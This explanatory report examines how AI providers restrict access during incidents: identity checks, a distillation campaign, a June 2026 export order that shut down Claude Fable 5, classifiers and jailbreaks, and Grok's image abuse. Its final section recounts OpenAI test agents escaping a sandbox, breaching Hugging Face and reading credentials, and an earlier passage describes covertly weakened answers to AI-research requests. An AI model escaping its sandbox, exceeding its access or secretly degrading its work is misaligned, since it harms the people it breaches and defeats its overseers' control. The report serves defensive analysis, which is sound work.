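The system also relies heavily on the companies that build the apps. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them, and it asks apps to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. An app must also send the identifier separately for each type of service, such as text, images or voice. Sometimes an app reaches the provider through another company. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how one such intermediary passes identifiers on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If any company in the chain leaves the identifier out, the provider cannot tell the users apart.

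### One user with thousands of accounts

A provider can have the opposite problem when one user controls many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method known as distillation. Companies often use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. But Anthropic said these companies had broken its terms and that the copies were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

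According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI companies made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

That is an average of about 667 exchanges per account. Anthropic now allows 4,000 requests a minute on its lowest standard tier for Fable 5.2, so one account could send 667 requests in ten seconds. Even the much tighter cap in the token bucket example, with 20 requests at once and another every ten seconds, would allow 667 in under two hours. An average account in the campaign could have stayed within either limit.

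To halve the total number of exchanges with a per-account limit, Anthropic would have had to hold a typical account to about 333 over the whole campaign, which would also have cut off many ordinary customers. Such a limit might have slowed Moonshot more, because its hundreds of accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

Banning the accounts one by one was not enough either, because new ones replaced them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

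A provider can limit banned users' access through replacement accounts by finding those accounts faster or by making them slower to obtain. If the provider takes 24 hours to find and ban an account, and the user needs one hour to replace it, the user has a working account for 24 hours out of every 25, or 96% of the time. If the provider finds each account in an hour, this falls to 50%. If finding an account still takes 24 hours but stricter sign-up checks make each replacement take two days, it falls to 33%. Stricter sign-up checks can therefore reduce access as much as faster detection, although they also delay honest new customers.

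Anthropic identified the campaigns by comparing accounts. A single prompt might look harmless, but tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts did not. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. Once a provider knows that accounts are linked, it can apply one limit to the whole group or ban them all at once.

Restricting a user's access takes time, and the user may adapt quickly. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

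After the February disclosure, Anthropic tightened its checks on some accounts, including education and start-up accounts, and shared technical information with other AI companies and cloud companies. In a September report, it again named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the companies copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covered activity from December 2025 onwards, so some of the copying may have happened before February, and the report does not prove that the new measures failed.

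### Blocking a group or region

The three companies should not have had access to Claude. Anthropic does not sell access in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. To enforce this rule, it needs to know where a customer is and who owns the customer's business.

Location is easier to check because a request's internet address gives the provider a rough idea of the user's country without asking the user anything. A provider can quickly block a region during an incident, for instance if an attack comes mainly from one country. But this also blocks every innocent user there, and it doesn't stop attackers elsewhere.

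An internet address does not show a person's nationality or who owns a company. Requests from a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore may look like those of any other business there. To find the owner, the provider has to check company records, which takes longer and works only if the customer has given its real name.

The February case shows that a regional ban may not stop an organisation with enough money and motivation, but it can still keep out people who would make little effort to get in. This helps when harm grows with the number of users, but not when the main danger is a single determined group.

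### Admitting only an approved list

With an approved list, the provider serves only customers it trusts, so it does not have to recognise attackers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping such a list ready for incidents in which the attackers are unknown or very numerous, so that some customers can continue working.

A provider has to draw up its list of approved customers before an incident. If it starts vetting them only after shutting the model down, hospitals and power companies may have to wait in the same queue as everyone else. The provider also has to decide what it is approving, because if it approves a company with 50,000 employees, it trusts that company to control which of them use the model.

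OpenAI's approval to use its restricted cybersecurity models covers only a particular person or service, in a particular organisation and project, using a particular model and product. Customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber must also list the internet addresses they will use, so a stolen credential should not work from any other address. Proof of identity is not enough to get access, because a provider can know who someone is and still have no reason to trust them with a dangerous model.

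### The June 2026 shutdown

A provider can withdraw a model from everyone without knowing anything about its users. Withdrawal is therefore the simplest option when a narrower restriction depends on information the provider doesn't have. In June 2026, for example, a US government order against foreign users led Anthropic to shut out Americans as well.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped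 to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government learned of their report and contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. Accounts of the calls differ. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites one source who said that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns, and another, close to the company, who said that officials had given no details in the first call and had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The second source also said that Anthropic never refused to fix a problem.

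At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordering it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

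Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under US export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. The term also covers organisations incorporated outside the US. If Anthropic had blocked every internet address outside the country, a French tourist in Boston would still have had access. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

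The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for all customers that night. Its other models remained available.

The company already checked some users' identities. In April, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that people would need official identification for some of Claude's features. But these checks cover only "a few use cases", according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, and the company accepts a driver's licence as well as a passport. A driver's licence normally doesn't show nationality. A passport does, but someone with a French passport could still be a lawful US resident whom the order did not cover.

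Business customers made the problem harder because an American company's account may serve foreign employees, and its products may have foreign users. One customer that sued over the order had employees in Canada, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). To keep serving such customers, Anthropic would have had to ask each one to check its staff and users, and then trust the results.

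A hurried check of users could also have led to serious violations. If, for example, it had wrongly admitted 1% of 10 million foreign users trying to use Fable 5, Anthropic would have broken the order 100,000 times and could have faced criminal penalties. The company avoided this risk by shutting everyone out.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters. The Irish Times reported that officials had been worried for some time that Mythos could help attackers exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as the financial system. But the letter did not give Anthropic specific details of the concern.

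According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the same day that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and after the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could take a few weeks. Administration officials also told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities through Fable 5.

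David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, presented the order as a last resort. He said that the jailbreak had made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had itself evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that the government's AI testing centre carries out such assessments.

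Anthropic thought the order was out of proportion to the problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

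Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to establish a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

At the end of June, after reviewing the Amazon report with the government, Anthropic said that in one case Fable 5 had gone beyond finding a vulnerability and had written code to show how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight could produce the same demonstration.

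The main disagreement is over how much the jailbreak unlocked. If it gave people the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, each extra day of public access could have been dangerous. If it only produced results that weaker models would also give, cutting off Fable 5 did little to protect anyone, because attackers could use those models instead.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic named the models it had tested and described what they could do, so others could try to check its results, while officials described the danger only in general terms. Anthropic also said the government's own testers had found both its old and new safeguards extremely strong. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, and its tests covered only the reported technique, so they could not rule out that a skilled attacker would find a more powerful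 one. Anthropic itself expected people to eventually find jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request.

Lutnick was concerned about military intelligence in a few countries, but the order also covered foreigners everywhere else, including those in allied countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers called this unprecedented. One practical argument for such a broad order is that foreign spies are unlikely to identify themselves when they open an account. Anthropic's existing ban on customers in China had not kept out three Chinese AI companies, and a ban on a longer list of countries could have failed in the same way.

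### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June, and talks continued over the next two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

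This made identification much easier because Anthropic no longer had to establish the nationality of each person using Mythos 5. It only needed to know whether that person worked for an organisation on the list, and the organisations could manage that themselves. The exemption for Anthropic's employees was also useful because, as Rozenshtein had warned, export controls could keep the company's foreign researchers away from the model when they were needed to fix it.

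Fable 5 had far too many users for this approach, and it remained unavailable. On 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He said the department had evaluated the models' current risks and worked closely with Anthropic to approve Fable 5. Anthropic restored public access the next day, 19 days after the order, with a new safety classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported.

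| Date in June and July 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| From 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

### Preparing identity checks in advance

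A provider can restrict access only as selectively as its existing identity checks allow. The order of 12 June took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to design a nationality check, let alone collect documents from its users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded that AI companies and their customers should consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

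Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Asking all of them for a passport before they could use it would create a huge collection of sensitive records, and some users were already worried about the limited checks introduced in April. It would also exclude people who have no suitable documents.

Shortly after the shutdown, Anthropic revised its privacy policy to say it might ask users to verify their age or identity. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested the company might be preparing to bring Fable 5 back. According to The State of AI, Anthropic said the change was unrelated and would affect only a small number of users whose accounts it had flagged. The policy did not apply to business subscriptions, so it would not have solved the problem of foreign staff at American companies.

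Preparing for more likely incidents costs a provider much less. Safety identifiers let it block one user of an app without learning that person's name, although they would not have helped with an order based on nationality. The provider can also vet essential customers in advance and ask them to record which employees have access, along with any facts about those employees that a restriction might depend on. Anthropic knew which organisations were using Mythos 5 when the order arrived, but it still had to cut them all off because the order also applied to their foreign employees.

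## Restricting what a model will do

When a provider cannot tell attackers from other users, it can keep everyone's access in place and withdraw only the function that is causing harm. It can switch a feature off altogether, or it can check each request and either refuse the ones it flags or send them to a weaker model.

### Feature switches

A feature switch is a setting that the provider's software reads before it runs a function. Suppose a chatbot can write text, search the web and edit photographs, and people start using the editing function to make abusive pictures. An engineer can change the setting so that the software rejects every editing request, while writing and searching work as before. The setting is stored outside the program, so the provider does not have to release new software. The provider can also switch the feature off only in one country, or only for users who do not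 pay.

Switching off a function blocks every request for it regardless of content, so it is quick and predictable, but it also blocks harmless requests such as brightening a holiday photo. The switch has to cover every route to the function. If the same image model serves a website, a phone app and outside developers, switching it off on the website leaves it available through the app and to the developers.

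Some dangerous abilities can't be switched off separately because they depend on the same skills as harmless ones. For example, a model finds security flaws in software by reading code, which is also how it helps with ordinary programming. To block the search for flaws and keep the programming help, the provider has to sort requests by content, which is what a safety classifier does.

### The safety margin

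When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. An ambiguous request clearly concerns security but could come from a defender, such as one to find vulnerabilities in a program. A harmful request is clearly dangerous, such as one to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of vulnerabilities). The classifiers block both ambiguous and harmful requests.

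Providers also block some requests that are probably benign, because classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin. For example, a classifier might give each request a risk score from 0 to 100. Most harmful requests score above 60, but a cleverly worded one scores 45. If the provider blocks everything above 60, that request gets through. If it blocks everything above 40, it stops that request along with every harmless one that scores between 40 and 60.

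Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users, but it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

The margin also reduces what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. In Anthropic's terms, a minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. By the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor, including the one Amazon's researchers found.

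Tests before the launch partly supported this confidence. According to Anthropic, outside hackers competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it can catch attackers before they use one at scale.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

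When one of these classifiers flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and tells the user. Because the user still gets an answer, a false positive is less disruptive than it would be if the system refused. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

Falling back to a weaker model suits dangers that come from a model's superior ability. If only Fable 5 can complete a difficult step in an attack, the request can safely go to Opus 4.8, provided that Opus 4.8's own safeguards cover any harm it can do. Fallback would not help against abusive images, because a mediocre image model can make those too.

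The classifier Anthropic added in June blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The level of detail matters because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot judge whether the gain justifies the additional false flags.

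Anthropic had the classifier ready 18 days after the order, and the model was offline in the meantime. A provider that needs to act within the hour can instead lower the score at which its existing classifier blocks requests, which takes changing one number. But this makes the classifier stricter about everything it covers, while a retrained classifier can target one technique.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

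When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The classifier would block 990 harmful requests and about 500,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
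|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 990 | 499,995 |
| Allowed | 10 | 99,499,005 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |

Only one blocked request in 506 is harmful. In general, if a share b of all requests is harmful, and the classifier blocks a share c of those and a share f of the rest, the harmful share of blocked requests is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, most blocked requests are harmless unless f is tiny too.

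Users notice even a 0.5% false positive rate because they send many requests. In a session of ten requests, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. Wrong flags are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users, so a security engineer may see several a day while a novelist never sees one.

Now suppose the provider responds to an incident by making the classifier stricter, so that it catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The stricter classifier stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 1.5 million more harmless ones, or about 167,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be justified if each of the nine could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for most other kinds of misuse.

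An incident can also make harmful requests more common, so that they make up a larger share of what is blocked. If attackers send 100,000 harmful requests instead of 1,000, the original classifier stops 99,000 of them and still blocks about 500,000 harmless ones. About one blocked request in six is then harmful. A setting that is too strict for an ordinary week can therefore be reasonable during an attack, but there is reason to relax it afterwards.

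People cannot check all the flagged requests. At one minute each, the 500,985 requests blocked in the first example would take one person more than four years of full-time work. A slower, more accurate second classifier could check them instead. If it cleared 95% of the harmless requests and kept blocking 99% of the harmful ones, wrongly blocked requests would fall from about 500,000 to 25,000, while harmful requests that got through would rise from 10 to about 20. These figures assume that an attacker who fools the second classifier is no more likely to fool the first.

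### Hidden restrictions

Anthropic also originally had Fable 5 give deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, to requests for help with developing advanced language models, such as building the systems used to train them. These requests did not fall back to another model. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the methods from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests. They included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations and retraining a small part of the model.

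Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Complaints began within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. They mainly argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

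Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after the launch. Flagged requests on this subject would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) gives the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic had chosen an invisible safeguard, which can be narrower, because it wanted to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

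The case for secrecy is stronger during an incident, because attackers can learn from a notice which of their prompts the provider has caught. But secrecy also makes it harder for the provider to find and correct its false positives. Without a notice, a user whose harmless request was restricted may not know to complain. They may assume that the model is bad at the task, or use the weakened answer without realising that anything is wrong with it.

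### Narrowing the biology block

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial work in biology can look very similar. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

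Two months later, the company narrowed the block, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and spelled out harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Then they produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be misused.

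In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

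The 85% figure measures only how often the classifier intervenes. A provider could reach the same figure by making a classifier more accurate or by making it more permissive. To tell which happened, outsiders would also need to know how many harmful requests the new version misses, which Anthropic did not publish with the announcement.

The cybersecurity classifiers became less strict with the next version of the model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of the reduction came from greater precision, and some came from a rule change that let the public model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still redirected requests to write exploits or carry out penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system). The technique in Amazon's report had mainly led Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, so the new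 rules allowed much of what had set off the June dispute.

### Grok's image tools

In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI restricted the image functions of its chatbot, Grok, in several steps. Grok was built into Musk's social network, X, and also had its own website and app. Around the end of December, people on X had begun asking Grok to undress real people in photographs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images in that time, or 190 a minute, including 23,000 of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The figure for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have made it too high or too low by about a fifth. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively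 estimated 1.8 million sexualised images, counting only those of women.

The first restriction was a paywall. According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), Grok began telling users on X on 9 January that they needed a subscription to create or edit images, but the separate Grok app still let people do so without subscribing. A paywall reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but it does not stop subscribers from making the same pictures.

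Five days later, X announced restrictions on content, which DW quoted. The later steps in the table come from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator.

| When | What the company restricted | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Creating and editing any image | Non-paying users of Grok on X |
| 14 January | Editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing | All users of Grok's account on X, including subscribers |
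| 14 January | Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | Users of Grok on X in places where such images are illegal |
| January, exact date not given | Generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing | Users of the separate Grok service |
| By October | Pornographic images, and sexually explicit chat with Grok's "companion" characters | Users of the separate Grok service in the UK |

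On X itself, the number of public images fell sharply. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of such images there was below 10% by 13 or 14 January. X announced its content restrictions only on the 14th, so the paywall or earlier unannounced changes may partly explain the decline.

But people could still make the images. AI Forensics, a European research group, reported with the magazine Wired that Grok's own website and app produced far more explicit material than Grok on X, including full nudity. On 19 January, the group was still finding images from Grok's generator that appeared to show minors. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes an analysis of user-generated content from mid-January, which found that an overwhelming majority of the content examined showed nudity or sexual activity. That is weaker evidence,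 because xAI had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content, and such images don't necessarily show real people.

In the most direct test, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable.

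After Reuters asked xAI for comment, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%) on 27 and 28 January, down from 82%. Reuters could not tell whether the fall came from changes to the model, changes to its rules or chance, and chance is a reasonable explanation with so few prompts. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the test does not show whether xAI had blocked it.

Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and none of them produced an image. So it was technically possible to block these requests, and Grok's restrictions were incomplete because of xAI's design choices or how well it implemented them.

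### How regulators responded to the Grok restrictions

Officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted blocks on Grok soon after X's announcement, and Ofcom called the measures a welcome development. Reuters' results suggest that the announcement alone was poor evidence that the problem was over. California's attorney general still ordered X and Grok on 16 January to stop generating nonconsensual explicit images, and the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

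Ofcom had begun investigating X on 12 January, but its powers covered only some of the ways of using Grok. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share, as they do on X. The Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person in private, unless the image is pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate illegal images made on the separate Grok service. The restrictions on that service followed discussions between Ofcom and the company, now called SpaceXAI.

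X had also left Grok out of the reports that EU law requires very large platforms to make each year on the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports had mentioned Grok as a possible risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included all three variants of Grok, because each is either part of X or closely enough related to it. A company that has not listed in advance the ways users can reach a function is likely to miss some when it has to block them quickly.

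The investigations have moved much more slowly than the restrictions. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet reached a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The Commission's case was still undecided in early December.

### When the harm moves elsewhere

How much harm a narrow restriction prevents depends on what people do after it blocks them. Suppose a function produces 10,000 abusive images a day until the provider switches it off. If 30% of the users move to the provider's app, where two thirds of their requests succeed, they still make 2,000 images a day. If all of them move, they make about 6,700. The provider can restrict the app too, but it can't stop users who move to another company's model.

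There is some evidence that people who want sexual deepfakes do move elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined the spring of 2025, when the large website MrDeepfakes closed and the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images. It compared the number of posts on a forum for "adult requests" on the message board 4chan with a synthetic control, an estimate of how many posts the forum would have had without these events. The forum averaged about 3,300 more posts than the estimate, and most of these posts were requests for sexual deepfakes.

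That result is suggestive but not conclusive. The study compared the forum with only nine others, so even the strongest possible result would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance, and that is the result it found. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days just before the bill passed, so some of the extra posts may have come from people catching up.

Much of this harm was never on large platforms. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. For 22 members, they found pages that paired the person's portrait or biography with a link to an undressing app. Only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The researchers concluded that most of the harm is on small sites, often based outside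 the EU, and they want the EU's new ban on undressing apps to also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

Still, the restrictions on X probably prevented a good deal of harm. The New York Times reported that Grok's output over a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Many of the people making these images had presumably not been using those sites, and were using a free tool inside an app they already had open. Someone who has to find an obscure website and pay for it may not bother. Victims also benefit when a picture no longer appears in public replies, even if someone can still make it privately.

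Blocking dangerous knowledge likewise prevents little harm if rival models can supply it. Anthropic made this argument about the technique in Amazon's report. The biology block is better justified, because Anthropic believes that Fable 5 can give help that people cannot get elsewhere. That justification will weaken if another company releases an equally capable model without similar safeguards, because the block will then prevent less harm while still producing false positives.

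## Stopping an agent that is already acting

A chatbot's harmful answer usually does no damage until somebody acts on it, but an agent acts on its own answers. A program sends the model the task and a record of everything done so far, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This loop can repeat without anyone taking part, so an agent can go on doing harm while the user who started it is asleep.

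An agent also needs credentials for the systems it works on, such as a customer database or a company's email. These come from whoever runs each system, and they still work after the model's provider has closed the user's account.

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. If an agent is moving records to a new database and deletes each batch from the old one after copying it, stopping it halfway leaves both databases incomplete. Someone then has to work out which database holds which records before other software can safely use them. Responders should save the agent's log when they stop it, because the log shows the last command the agent completed.

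Newer agents are also more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models gave up and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them. One newer model spent an hour finding a way out and then posted to GitHub. Restrictions that would have stopped older agents may therefore only delay newer ones.

### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI's July incident shows that agents can act quickly and that people may be slow to respond. The company was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

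Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack. Most failed, according to Fortune (2026), but together they gradually opened a way in. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the campaign's length as roughly four and a half days, so the agents averaged about 160 actions an hour. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

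| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On-call staff investigate and advise that they need not stop the test. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
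| 9 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins. |
| 11 July | Agents breach Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13 July | The attack ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face. |
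| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. It contained them on 5 July but restarted the tests two days later, and the agents got out through a different weakness. The company has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

The alert on 19 July came too late to help Hugging Face, but agents were still active inside OpenAI. Responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, including keys and other credentials, from one of OpenAI's secure stores. They also took full control of one of the company's machines.

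### Making tools read-only

A provider or customer can leave an agent running but prevent it from changing anything. Most databases and file stores have separate read and write permissions, so an administrator can remove the write permission from the agent's credential. A customer service agent could still look up an order, but it could not cancel the order or issue a refund. The user keeps part of the service, and responders can watch what the agent tries to do next.

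The system that holds the data has to enforce the restriction. If an administrator only adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it not to write data, the model may ignore the line or lose track of it. OpenAI found that its long-running model became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer.

Some tools are hard to make read-only. A web browser can display a page and submit a form, and a tool that runs code can do almost anything the machine's permissions allow. It may be easier to withdraw these tools altogether.

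Reading can also be harmful. In July, agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, which required no write access. The secrets they read at OpenAI included credentials that gave access to other systems. Restricting an agent to read-only access is therefore a good response when it keeps damaging records it is allowed to see, but a poor one when it is collecting credentials.

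### Requiring approval and pausing a session

If commands require approval, the program holds each one until someone accepts it. A slow reviewer therefore delays the agent's work but does not let a harmful command run.

However, people can't review every action at the speed the July agents worked. At 160 actions an hour and 30 seconds per review, an hour of an agent's work would take 80 minutes to review. If only one command in ten needed approval, the reviews would take eight minutes. But the provider would have to identify the risky commands correctly, and a reviewer who has just approved 50 harmless ones may not read the next one very carefully.

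OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can use a second model to review commands that need extra permissions. The reviewer either blocks risky commands or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI did not use the reviewer in the July tests. When it later tried the reviewer on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. That would probably have slowed the agents considerably, but a persistent agent could still succeed if the reviewer misses a single dangerous action.

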